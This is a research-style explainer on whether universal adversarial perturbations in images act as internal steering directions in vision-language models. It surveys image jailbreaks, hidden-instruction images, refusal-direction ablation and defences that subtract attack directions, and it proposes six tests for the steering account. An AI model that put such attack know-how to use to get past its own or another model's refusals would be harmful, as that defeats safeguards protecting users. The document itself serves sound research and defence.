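# Do universal adversarial perturbations act as internal steering directions in multimodal models?

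## What would it mean for a perturbation to act as a steering direction?

A universal adversarial perturbation is one fixed change to an input, usually an image, that makes a neural network go wrong on most inputs it is added to. Researchers first found such perturbations in image classifiers, where a faint pattern of pixel noise changes the predicted class of most photographs. Vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images, have a related weakness, but their failures vary more because they answer in text. A VLM may misdescribe the picture, repeat a sentence the attacker chose, or comply with a request it would normally refuse.

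A steering vector is a fixed vector added to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output, to change its behaviour. It might make the model flatter the user more or refuse less. Like a steering vector, a universal perturbation is the same for every input and has a fairly consistent effect, but it is added to the pixels rather than inside the network.

A universal perturbation may work by producing a steering direction. On this account, the network turns a fixed pattern of pixels into a roughly fixed shift in its activations, and that shift causes the attack's effect. A defender could then look for the shift and subtract it, but if the account is wrong, a defence built on one direction will miss most of what the attack does. To settle the question, we need to know how a VLM processes an image, and we need stricter evidence than a resemblance between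 the perturbation's effect and a steering direction.

### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs have three parts, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical arrangement. A vision encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the width the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, the projector is a small two-layer network that compresses each 2×2 block of encoder vectors into one image token. The language model receives the image tokens alongside the user's text tokens.

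According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the image encoder in Gemma 3, Google's open model family, divides an 896×896-pixel image into a 64×64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels on a side. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16×16, and a linear projection turns the result into 256 image tokens, each a vector. A pixel perturbation can therefore affect the language model only through these tokens, which are computed from about 2.4 million colour values.

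Inside the language model, each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer updates. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) writes the next state as the sum of the current state, the attention output, and the feed-forward network's output. Anything added to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. This additive structure makes adding a vector by hand a natural thing to try.

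Attention moves information between positions. According to *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), the query and key matrices in each attention layer determine where a token attends, the value matrix selects the content it picks up, and the output matrix writes that content back into the residual stream. If a(i,m) is the attention weight from text token i to image token m, and u(m) is the value vector of image token m, then the image's contribution to an attention head's output at position i is the sum of a(i,m)·u(m) over all image tokens. Text tokens have no other access to the image, and *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) builds on this fact to defend against images that carry an attacker's instructions. An altered image can therefore change the answer only by changing the weights a or the values u.

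Suppose a perturbation added the same vector c to the value vector of every image token in an attention head and left the attention weights unchanged. The head's output at position i would then change by c times the total attention weight that token i places on the image tokens, however that weight was distributed among them. This uniform change is the closest an image can come to producing a steering vector inside an attention head.

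Token order also matters, because a causal mask lets each token attend only to earlier ones. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) notes that image tokens get no information from text that comes later. In the common layout, where the image comes before the question, the activations at the image tokens are the same whatever the user asks. The mask thus guarantees the same shift at those tokens when only the question varies, so a consistent shift across prompts is informative only at the text positions.

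Not every model fits this outline. Qwen3-VL uses a design called DeepStack, which also adds features from intermediate encoder layers to the outputs of the first three language-model layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) fed the language model's input and these later entry points different versions of a photograph, with one object recoloured. In the 8B and 32B Qwen3-VL models, recolouring the object at the input changed 65–74% of the answers about it, and recolouring it at the later entry points changed none. In the original DeepStack model, the later entry points changed 63% of answers and the input changed 5%. Measuring only at the language model's input could therefore capture nearly all of the image's effect in one model and miss most of it in another. Some newer models have no separate encoder and feed image patches straight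 into the language model, a line of designs that *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces.

### Universal across what?

A perturbation can be universal in three ways. The same noise may work across images, one altered image may work across prompts, or a perturbation may work across models, including ones the attacker never had access to. *GhostPrompt* (2026) sorts the earlier literature this way, and most studies establish only one of the three.

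The label "universal" can mislead. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) uses an attack that its inventors call universal, and explains that the word refers to prompts. The attacker trains one complete image against a pool of 60 questions. That image does not look like a photograph, and it is not trained to work when added to one. To apply the attack to ordinary pictures, *VisInject* needs a second network that converts the image into faint noise.

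Whether a perturbation works across models is a separate question. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found that their perturbations for one image classifier also fooled others, and called them "doubly universal". Transfer between VLMs has been harder to achieve. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a large search for images that break a model's refusals and also work on other VLMs. The search mostly failed, with partial success only between closely related models, such as two copies of a model that differed in some additional training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) instead studied images that only spoil captions and answers. These transferred when two systems had vision encoders from the same family, and sharing a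 language model hardly helped.

Universality across images is the main challenge for the steering account, because the perturbation has to shift the activations in the same way for every image, even though the clean activations differ. The account does not cover universality across models, since a direction is a list of coordinates in one network's activation space, and another network may have different coordinates or a different number of them. When a perturbation does transfer between models, a shared encoder is the first explanation to check.

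### Steering vectors, ablation and probes

Steering vectors are usually made by averaging differences in activations. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) pair each question with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and one not. They record the residual stream at each answer and average the differences over many questions to get a difference-in-means vector, s. To steer the model, they add λs to the residual stream at the same layer, where λ sets the strength.

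Even vectors built for steering often fail. Across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, they moved about a third of the test samples in the wrong direction, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A universal perturbation that fails on many images could therefore still be a steering direction.

Ablation removes a direction instead of adding it. Given a direction r of length one, it replaces each activation h with h − (r·h)r, which sets the component along r to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If r is (1, 0, 0), the activation (3, 1, 4) becomes (0, 1, 4). In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They added this direction at only one layer but ablated it at every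 layer and token position, so that later layers could not restore it. In 13 chat models, they showed that adding the direction causes refusals and ablating it stops them. Few claims about directions in language models have been supported by both tests, and a claim that a perturbation acts as a steering direction should aim for the same standard.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. Its accuracy measures how easily one can read some fact off the activations. For instance, one could train a probe to tell perturbed images from clean ones. High accuracy would show that the perturbation changes the activations in a detectable way, but not that this change contributes to the model's bad answer, because the probe only reads the activations and doesn't intervene on them.

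In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to keep track of a changing state and write it down as they went. A probe could read the current state in every version of the model they trained. But when they changed the internal value, the versions differed in whether they carried out the next step from the new one.

### When a fixed pixel change gives a fixed internal change

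Let h(x) be the activation at some chosen layer and position when the model processes image x. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of its derivatives, with one entry for each pair of activation and pixel value, giving how fast the first changes as the second does. For a small perturbation v,

h(x + v) − h(x) ≈ J(x)v.

The left side is the activation shift. In a purely linear network J would be the same matrix for every image, and every perturbation whatsoever would act as a steering vector, if often a useless one. Real networks are not linear. Which units are active and where attention goes depend on the picture, so J depends on x. Let J̄ be the average Jacobian over many images. Then

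J(x)v = J̄v + (J(x) − J̄)v.

The first term is the same for all images and is a steering vector in the ordinary sense. The second changes from image to image. The steering account holds only if the second term is small compared with the first for the particular v in question. J(x) can still vary a great deal along other pixel patterns.

An effective universal perturbation does not necessarily meet the condition. Khrulkov and Oseledets used this approximation to construct theirs, searching for the v that maximizes the total length of the vectors J(x)v over a batch of images. With 64 images, they found perturbations that changed the predicted class of up to 60% of 50,000 test images. But their objective depends only on the lengths of the shifts, so shifts that all point the same way score no higher than equally long shifts that point in different directions.

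A simple ratio tells the two apart. Take the activation shifts on a set of inputs and define

shared fraction = squared norm of the mean shift / mean squared norm of the shifts.

Suppose a toy layer has three units, and we measure its shifts on three images. If the shifts are (2, 0.1, 0), (1.9, −0.2, 0.1) and (2.1, 0, −0.1), their mean is about (2, −0.03, 0), with squared norm 4.00. The individual squared norms are 4.01, 3.66 and 4.42, which average 4.03, so the shared fraction is 4.00/4.03, or about 0.99. If the shifts are instead (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), their mean is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67), with squared norm 1.33. The individual squared norms average 4, so the shared fraction is 0.33. The squared norms sum to 12.09 in the first set and 12 in the second, so an attacker who maximised that sum would barely favour shifts in a shared direction over shifts in unrelated ones.

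The ratio is the fraction of the shifts' squared size that a single fixed vector can reproduce, and one minus the ratio is the remaining error. Unrelated shifts do not bring the ratio to zero, because n perpendicular shifts of equal length give 1/n. Three such shifts give the 0.33 above, while 200, one per image, would give 0.005. Any such ratio therefore has to be reported with the number of inputs.

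Work on steering more often uses the cosine of the angle between vectors. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measures agreement by the cosine between each activation difference and the resulting steering vector, and finds that higher values go with more reliable steering. Both measures are useful, but cosine ignores length and the shared fraction does not. For example, the shifts (4, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) agree perfectly by cosine but have a shared fraction of 0.67, because a fixed push of average size is half the first image's shift and twice each of the other two.

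The Jacobian gives an approximation for small v, and after dozens of layers even faint noise may have effects that the first-order term misses. This matters little for measurement, since anyone with access to the model can run it with and without the perturbation and record the true shift. A perturbation can also act as a steering direction at one layer and position but not at another. A shift that is nearly constant where the image leaves the encoder passes through further layers that respond differently to each image and question, so by the last text token it may point in different directions for different inputs. Conversely, shifts that vary in the encoder could converge on one direction in later layers.

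### Six tests

The claim that a perturbation works as a steering direction breaks down into six things one can check.

1. Agreement: the activation shifts on different inputs have a high shared fraction.
2. Low rank: a few directions account for most of the shifts' squared size.
3. Addition: adding the mean shift to the activations of a clean input reproduces the behaviour.
4. Removal: taking the direction out of the activations of a perturbed input stops the behaviour.
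5. Control: the same addition or removal along a random direction of equal size does neither.
6. Alignment: the shift points the same way as a direction that someone found independently for that behaviour, from ordinary inputs.

Low rank is a weaker condition than agreement. The shifts (2, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) lie on one line, so their rank is one, but they cancel and their shared fraction is zero. Ablating that line would remove both shifts, but adding a fixed vector could not reproduce both. Real measurements tend to be less clear-cut. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, studied harmless image changes that flip a VLM's answer, such as a smudge on a robot's camera lens. They recorded the shift at the last prompt token for 255 pairs of images in Qwen3-VL-8B, whose activations there have 4,096 dimensions. The leading direction accounted for 15.6% to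 21.2% of the squared shift, depending on the layer, compared with 0.6% for random Gaussian data. The shifts are therefore structured, but far from lying along a single direction. The mean shift cannot account for more than the leading direction does, so the shared fraction here is at most about 21%. Nobody had optimised these image changes, so the shifts from an attack could look quite different.

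In the addition test, the size of the vector matters as much as its direction. Shih and colleagues took two effective steering vectors, one for turning present tense into past in a Qwen model and one for English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, and compared them with the activation change that occurs naturally when the model does the task. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural change, and when scaled down to its size they did almost nothing. A fair test of a perturbation therefore adds the mean activation shift it produces, at its original size. If the behaviour appears only at fifty times that size, the direction can cause the behaviour, but it is probably not how the perturbation causes it. *VISOR++* (2025) describes images that researchers optimised to copy the effect of a steering vector, which suggests that an image can steer a model in this way, but not that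 the usual attacks do.

A removal test that subtracts an input's own activation shift proves nothing, because the subtraction restores the clean activation by definition. A more informative test estimates the direction on some inputs and removes it from others. Nguyen and colleagues' test falls between these two. For images that force a fixed output, they average the change in value vectors over the tokens of one image and call the result the common push. Removing it stopped 90% of successful attacks of one type and 54% of another, compared with 8% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the tokens within each image share a push, but it doesn't show whether different attacked images share one, because each image's push was computed from that image and its clean original. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the directions they remove carry ordinary visual information, including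 what the model needs to read text in a picture. A removal that stops the attack by impairing the model's vision should not count, so the same experiment should also measure performance on clean images.

A steering direction must outperform random vectors, but that test is fairly easy to pass. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) compared steering vectors in four models with random vectors of equal length and two harder controls: vectors computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated outputs as much as the true vectors did. The true vectors raised the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1, while all three kinds of control had effects near zero. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the Llama model responded only to the right vector, but the Qwen model also responded to several other structured vectors of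 the same size. Outperforming random vectors therefore does not show that a direction is the right one, and the better comparison is with the shift from some other perturbation or task.

Alignment is the test I would trust least if it stood alone, were it not that so many studies lean on it.

Raj tested whether steering vectors with a high cosine similarity also affect each other's behaviours. Across 1,176 measurements of vector pairs, the correlation was 0.29, and cosine similarity barely predicted the size of the effect. A low cosine similarity doesn't rule out a shared effect either. Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts and got cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, though the vectors steered about equally well. A shift nearly perpendicular to the known direction might still produce the behaviour, and testing this requires adding or removing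 the shift.

### Other ways a fixed perturbation could work

A perturbation can succeed on most inputs and still fail these tests. In the alternative closest to a single steering direction, the perturbation moves activations within a subspace of several directions, in a different mixture for each input. The shared fraction would then be low but the rank still small, and a defender would have to remove several directions at once. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing four directions per attention head brought attack success close to zero, while removing 32 random directions per head still left it at 36%. However, their method removes directions in every head of every layer, so the total is far more than four. It also recomputes the directions for each image, so the result does not establish one fixed subspace that all attacked images share.

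Another account is that the image carries an encoded message. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) surveys attacks that hide instructions in an image or a sound, which the model then follows as if they were text. Some of these images work like a soft prompt, a sequence of optimised vectors that stands in for words. Because a sentence depends on word order, this account implies that the pattern across image tokens should matter. Replacing each token's shift with the average over all tokens should therefore destroy a message but preserve a steering effect. The account is most plausible for attacks that produce a long, exact string such as a web address, since it is hard to see how one vector, repeated at every position, could produce it.

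A third possibility, also listed by Jain and colleagues, is that an altered image draws attention to misleading features or away from the relevant ones. In the formula for an attention head, the damage would then come from the weights a rather than the values u. This is hard to distinguish from steering because, if every text token attends to the same odd image token, each copies the same value vector and the text positions show a consistent shift. Adding or removing that shift could then have the effects expected of a steering direction. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to intervene earlier, for example by running the perturbed image with the attention weights from the clean one.

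Finally, the perturbation may just destroy visual information that the model needs to answer. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested something similar for classifiers. Their perturbations resembled the patterns that excite edge-detecting units, and they proposed that the noise disrupts low-level image understanding by filling the picture with false edges. The best support for this account in VLMs comes from Liu and Lao, who automatically compared 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked responses from four models. The attack changed 66.4% of the answers, but only 50 (0.756%) contained anything related to the attacker's chosen content, and two contained it word for word. BLIP-2 did not react at all, while the other three models changed their answers at least 99% of the time. Some of the chosen content may have been lost because the second network partly erases it when converting the image to noise, so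 the gap between how often answers change and how often they contain the attacker's content may be smaller for other attacks.

A perturbation that only disrupts the model can also have a high shared fraction. Noise that pushes every image towards the same meaningless region of activation space would pass the agreement test and probably the removal test, and a random direction of equal size might well be harmless. But adding the noise's mean shift to a clean image would produce vague or wrong descriptions, whereas adding a steering direction would produce a specific behaviour, such as a chosen sentence or compliance.

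## Why can one perturbation fool a model on most inputs?

The theory of universal perturbations comes from work on image classifiers, which are easier to analyse than VLMs because they answer with one label from a fixed list. The label changes when the input crosses a surface in input space called a decision boundary. Photographs of dogs, bridges and teapots lie far apart in pixel space, and each is near a different part of the boundary, so it is surprising that adding the same small perturbation v moves nearly all of them across it.

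### The 2016 discovery

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such steps for six well-known classifiers. Writing k(x) for the label the network gives to image x, they call v universal if

‖v‖ ≤ ε and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − η.

The probability is over natural images, ε caps the size of the perturbation, and η is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail. The perturbation succeeds on an image if it changes the network's original answer, even from one wrong label to another. The new label can be any other label and can differ between images.

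Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current perturbation v already changes. For each remaining image x, it finds the smallest change to v that moves x + v across the decision boundary, adds that change to v, and brings v back within the size limit. They ran it on 10,000 training images, about ten per class, and tested the result on 50,000 others. No pixel value changed by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The perturbations changed 78–94% of the labels on the network they were made for and remained partly effective on the other five.

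| Perturbation made for | Labels changed on that network | Range on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42–72% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 40–74% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 46–51% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39–46% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 56–73% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 54–74% |

The algorithm also needs little data. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, it found a perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's labels on more than 30% of new images.

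Models assigned most of the fooled images to a few "dominant labels". For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received under the perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all of them pointed at one label. The algorithm had not been set up to target those labels. The researchers guessed that the labels occupy large regions of image space, so perturbed images are likely to land in them. The pattern fits the steering account but doesn't require it, since images pushed in different ways inside the network could still land in the same large region.

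### Do the boundaries face the same way?

The boundaries near different images must have something in common. If they faced in unrelated directions, no single step would do much better than random noise. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a typical image, ten times the length of their perturbation. (An average image has length 50,000.)

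"Universal adversarial perturbations" computes r(x) for each image, the shortest change that alters its label. The length of r(x) is the image's distance from the decision boundary, and r(x) is normal to the boundary, meaning it meets it at a right angle. The paper scales these normals to length one, makes them the columns of a matrix, and computes its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns as a group extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a two-class linear classifier, all the normals lie on one line, so only one singular value is above zero. For random vectors, the singular values decline slowly. CaffeNet's decline quickly, which means that most of its normals lie near a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the roughly 150,000 of pixel space.

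Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular directions and added it to images they had not used to find those directions. It changed 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length from the whole of pixel space and 85% for the optimised perturbation. Knowing the boundaries' orientation therefore nearly quadruples a random vector's success, but accounts for less than half of the optimised perturbation's effect. They attribute the gap to the algorithm, which picks the best direction in the subspace rather than a random one.

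Random noise rarely changes a model's answer because almost all of it runs parallel to the decision boundary. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that when an image lies near a flat boundary, the chance that random noise of a given size pushes it across shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. In experiments on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. Only 2.6% of those images changed label under any of 2,000 random perturbations up to five times as large as the attack. The paper also proves that for a linear classifier, under mild conditions on the data, an attack computed for one image will probably work on other images of the same class. Transfer between classes is harder, because a step that moves images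 of class A towards class B moves images of class B further from A.

### The flat-boundary theorem

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turns the idea into two theorems. Both assume that every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, so perturbation sizes are multiples of that distance.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, or at least that the region around the image is no wider than a flat boundary would make it. It also assumes an m-dimensional subspace S that contains most of every normal. Precisely, the projection of r(x) onto S must have length at least 1 − ξ for almost every image, so ξ = 0 means that the normals lie entirely inside S. Then there is a vector v with

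‖v‖ ≤ √(em) / (η(1 − ξ))

such that, for at least a share 1 − η of images, either x + v or x − v gets a new label. Here e is the constant 2.718.

Suppose v is drawn at random from S. Under the flat model, either v or −v crosses the boundary if the component of v along r(x) has size at least 1. A random vector's length is spread over m dimensions, so its component along any one line in S is typically 1/√m of its length. Making v longer by a factor of √m compensates for this, and dividing by η covers images for which the component is unusually small. For each image, at least a share 1 − η of the random vectors work. The average success rate over images and vectors is therefore at least 1 − η, so at least one vector must succeed on at least that share of the images. The proof doesn't construct such a vector, but it implies that good ones are common in S.

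Allowing a choice between x + v and x − v is a real weakness of the theorem. In a two-class linear classifier, the normals all lie on one line but point in opposite directions for the two classes, so a fixed v can fool only one class. If the classes are balanced, that is half the images, and the normals have rank one and a shared fraction of zero, in the terms used earlier for activation shifts. The theorem therefore guarantees less than the 2016 experiments showed, since those used one vector with one sign.

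Its bound is also large. A linear classifier with L classes has normals that span L − 1 dimensions, so with 1,000 classes and η = 0.2 the bound is about 260 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise needs very roughly √d times that distance in d dimensions, or about 390 times for an ImageNet photograph. For deep networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the normals usually need more dimensions than there are classes. The bound therefore doesn't explain why the perturbations found in practice are so small. It is only an upper bound, so a smaller perturbation could still fool a network with flat boundaries.

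### The curved-boundary theorem

The second theorem drops the assumption about the normals and replaces it with one about curvature. Take the plane that contains the image, its normal r(x), and a vector v from S, and look at the boundary in that slice. The theorem requires the boundary to bend around the image, so that the region with the original label fits inside a disc that touches the boundary at its nearest point. The number κ measures how strongly the boundary bends, and a larger κ means a smaller disc. This has to hold for almost every image, and for all but a share β of the directions in S. Then there is a vector v with

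‖v‖ ≤ √(2 log(2/η)/m) / κ + κ^(−1/2)

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − η − β of the images. This time it is a single vector with a single sign.

The proof again samples v at random from S. When m is large, a random v is nearly perpendicular to r(x), so it runs almost parallel to the nearest part of the boundary. It would miss that part if the boundary were flat, but it reaches the boundary because the boundary bends around the image. The theorem's formula gives the disc a radius of 1/(2κ), and a perpendicular step leaves the disc at length √(1/κ − 1), which the second term rounds up to κ^(−1/2). (The paper gives the radius as 1/κ, but its formula omits the factor of one half in the usual second-order expansion.) The first term allows for vectors that point partly away from the nearest boundary and must be longer to reach it. This term shrinks as m grows, because vectors that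 point strongly away become rarer, whereas in the flat theorem each extra dimension makes the bound worse.

With m = 100, η = 0.2, ξ = 0 and κ = 1, the flat bound is about 82 and the curved bound about 1.2. This comparison overstates the effect of curvature, because κ = 1 is too large. As Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) note in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, the boundary can bend around an image at its nearest point only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to that point. Otherwise another part of the boundary would be nearer. With the distance set to 1, the disc's radius must be at least 1, so the largest κ the theorem's formula allows is 0.5. At that value the curved bound is about 1.8. It rises to 5.3 at κ = 0.1 and 31 at κ = 0.01, and when κ is below about 0.003 the flat bound is smaller.

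In the 2016 experiments, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 was about 40 times as long as the distance to the boundary. This assumes that random noise of length 20,000 is about √d times that distance, which makes the distance about 50. With m = 100 and η = 0.2, the curved bound gives 40 at κ ≈ 0.008. Quite gentle curvature would therefore be enough, provided that many images share the directions in which it occurs.

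### Does curvature explain the attacks?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 images, they computed the matrix of second derivatives at the nearest boundary point. They then averaged the matrices and kept the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. On average, the boundary bends around the images most strongly along these directions. On new images, the average curvature along random directions in the subspace spanned by these eigenvectors was positive as long as the subspace had few dimensions.

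Then they drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length that random noise would need, or roughly 11 times the distance to the boundary. These vectors fooled nearly 85% of new images. The 2016 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors of the same length from the subspace of normals did clearly worse, which is the main evidence that the curvature of the boundaries matters in addition to their direction. Slices of the boundary along perturbations from the 2016 algorithm, which does not use curvature, were also strongly curved, while slices along random directions were nearly flat.

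Paiton and colleagues have since questioned how this line of work measures curvature. They tested earlier formulas on spheres, whose curvature is one over the radius. A formula from Moosavi-Dezfooli's later work had an average error of 24 on a circle whose true curvature is 1. It projects onto the boundary using a gradient that isn't scaled to length one. A nearly identical formula from another group does scale the gradient, and its errors in the test are exactly what one spurious zero among the reported curvatures would produce. The 2017 paper describes its operator as a true projection, so the flaw may not affect that paper much, although it gives no explicit formula for the projection. The subspace's 85% fooling rate doesn't depend on the curvature formula.

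In a ResNet-50 trained normally on CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary near test images tends to have negative mean curvature, so it mostly bends away from the images. This is compatible with the 2017 theorem, which needs positive curvature only along the shared directions, because every boundary point they examined had curvature of both signs. But they looked for the directions in which each image's own boundary is closest, not for directions that many images share, so nobody has yet checked the theorem's central assumption with the corrected method. They also found that networks that were easier to attack had more strongly curved boundaries.

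### Weaker assumptions and other causes

In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022) object that the 2017 theory's curvature conditions refer to the boundary point closest to each image, which is hard to find in practice, and that the theory guarantees a perturbation only inside a subspace that meets a demanding global condition. Their theory needs only the gradients at the images. For a two-class classifier that decides by the sign of a score f, they call a subspace V "adversarially viable" with parameters α and δ if, for at least a share 1 − δ of images, the projection of the unit-length gradient of f onto V has length at least α. If V is perpendicular to the gradient at some image, an attacker confined to V cannot change f there to first order.

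Their second ingredient is the margin, f(x) divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the boundary. If the gradient changes smoothly and is rarely weak, then for a small enough attack size ε,

fooling rate of V ≥ P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ,

where γ is the share of images with weak gradients. The attacker simply follows the part of the gradient that lies in V. Anyone with the model can estimate every term from held-out images.

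The k leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the gradient directions can be used to construct a viable subspace. If they account for a share s of the total variance, the subspace is viable with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²), for any α below √s. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, for example, δ is about 0.13, so at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient direction inside the subspace. In small experiments, including one on a network that tells handwritten zeros from eights, Dohmatob and colleagues found that the first eigenvalue was much larger than the rest and that perturbing images along its eigenvector alone fooled the model on many test images. The same method also works for networks that decode noisy radio signals, where *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses a matrix of averaged gradient products to compute a universal direction.

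The more flexible theory uses a looser definition of universality. Its fooling rate counts an image as fooled if at least one vector in V of length up to ε fools the model, so the attacker can choose a different vector for each image. Even when V is a single line, the attacker can choose the sign and length for each image. The results therefore show that many images are vulnerable within the same few dimensions, which is weaker than showing that one fixed perturbation fools them all.

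One of their theorems does concern a fixed direction, and it shows that a perturbation can be universal even if the network has no special direction. Suppose that the images of one class are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions and that everything outside the ball belongs to the other class. Then any step of length ε times the radius moves at least a share 1 − exp(−dε²/8) of the images out of the ball. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.1, that is about 98%. The direction doesn't matter, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Real classifiers are evidently not like this, since random vectors fooled only 10% of images in the 2016 test, but universality alone is still weak evidence for a steering direction.

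These theories take the trained network as given. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) examines how training produces the weakness. It studies two-layer networks on data in well-separated clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some networks can classify such data correctly and resist any perturbation much smaller than the distance between clusters. The paper proves that gradient flow, an idealised version of ordinary training, instead leads to networks that generalise well but can be fooled by a far smaller perturbation. Up to its sign, that perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same one works on most inputs and on every network trained this way.

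This would explain, without appealing to curvature, why perturbations transfer between classifiers. The 2017 paper instead proposes that networks share their curved directions, and it found small angles between the leading curved directions of LeNet and those of another CIFAR-10 network. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that low-dimensional subspaces of attack directions transfer well across architectures and datasets. The two explanations are compatible, because similar training on similar data could well give networks the same curved directions. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with either. It argues that attacks optimised against one frozen network are less effective than they could be, and it varies the network's weights and the data during the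 search.

### What the shared directions do

So far, we know only that the boundary is easy to cross along the shared directions. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) studied how the network uses these directions in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*. They repeated the curvature analysis separately for each class, then moved many images along the resulting directions and recorded the class scores.

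Each strongly curved direction was associated with a class. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, adding enough of one faint striped pattern made the network classify images of almost any kind as "frog", and another pattern made it classify frogs as something else. Directions along which the boundary was flat had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only the components of the images along the most curved directions, several networks retained much of their accuracy. Networks are vulnerable along these directions because they rely on them to classify ordinary photographs. This may also explain the dominant labels, since a perturbation built from a few class-specific directions will send most images to those few classes.

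The finding closest to the steering account comes from Jetley and colleagues, who plotted the frog score against the amount of the pattern. The curves for different images had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in height. The score was approximately a sum of two parts, one depending on the image's component along the pattern and the other on everything else. The same pixel change therefore had about the same effect on the score whatever the picture showed. A steering vector that acted directly on the frog score would do the same. But a class score is one number at the end of the network, and equal changes in it could come from activation shifts that differ from image to image.

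The curves were also roughly symmetric, with subtracting the frog pattern raising the frog score about as much as adding it. The curved-boundary theorem leads one to expect this. Its perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the normals, so their first-order effect is small and most of the effect comes from the second-order term, which is the same for v and −v. A simple steering account doesn't predict the symmetry, because changing the sign of v reverses the activation shift in the linear approximation J(x)v, and reversing a steering vector normally pushes the behaviour the other way.

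Symmetry doesn't rule out a fixed internal direction, though. An early unit, such as an edge detector, might respond to how strongly the stripes contrast but not to which ones are light and which are dark. Both v and −v would then excite it equally, and later layers could add the same "frog" vector in both cases. The perturbation would act as a steering direction after that unit but not before it. A simple test would be to run the model with v and with −v and compare the activation shifts layer by layer. If the shifts start out opposite and later agree, that would show where the network turns the pixel pattern into a direction.

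### Many pixel directions, perhaps one internal direction

A network can have more than one universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues obtained five for GoogLeNet by shuffling the order of the training images. No two had a normalised inner product above 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The random vectors from the curved subspace in 2017 were equally diverse. This diversity is one reason retraining a network on a handful of perturbations helps so little.

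Two random directions in an m-dimensional subspace have a typical inner product of about 1/√m. If the five perturbations are random draws from such a subspace, their inner products of at most 0.1 suggest that it has roughly a hundred dimensions or more. A defender who removed one pixel pattern from every image would leave nearly all of the others untouched.

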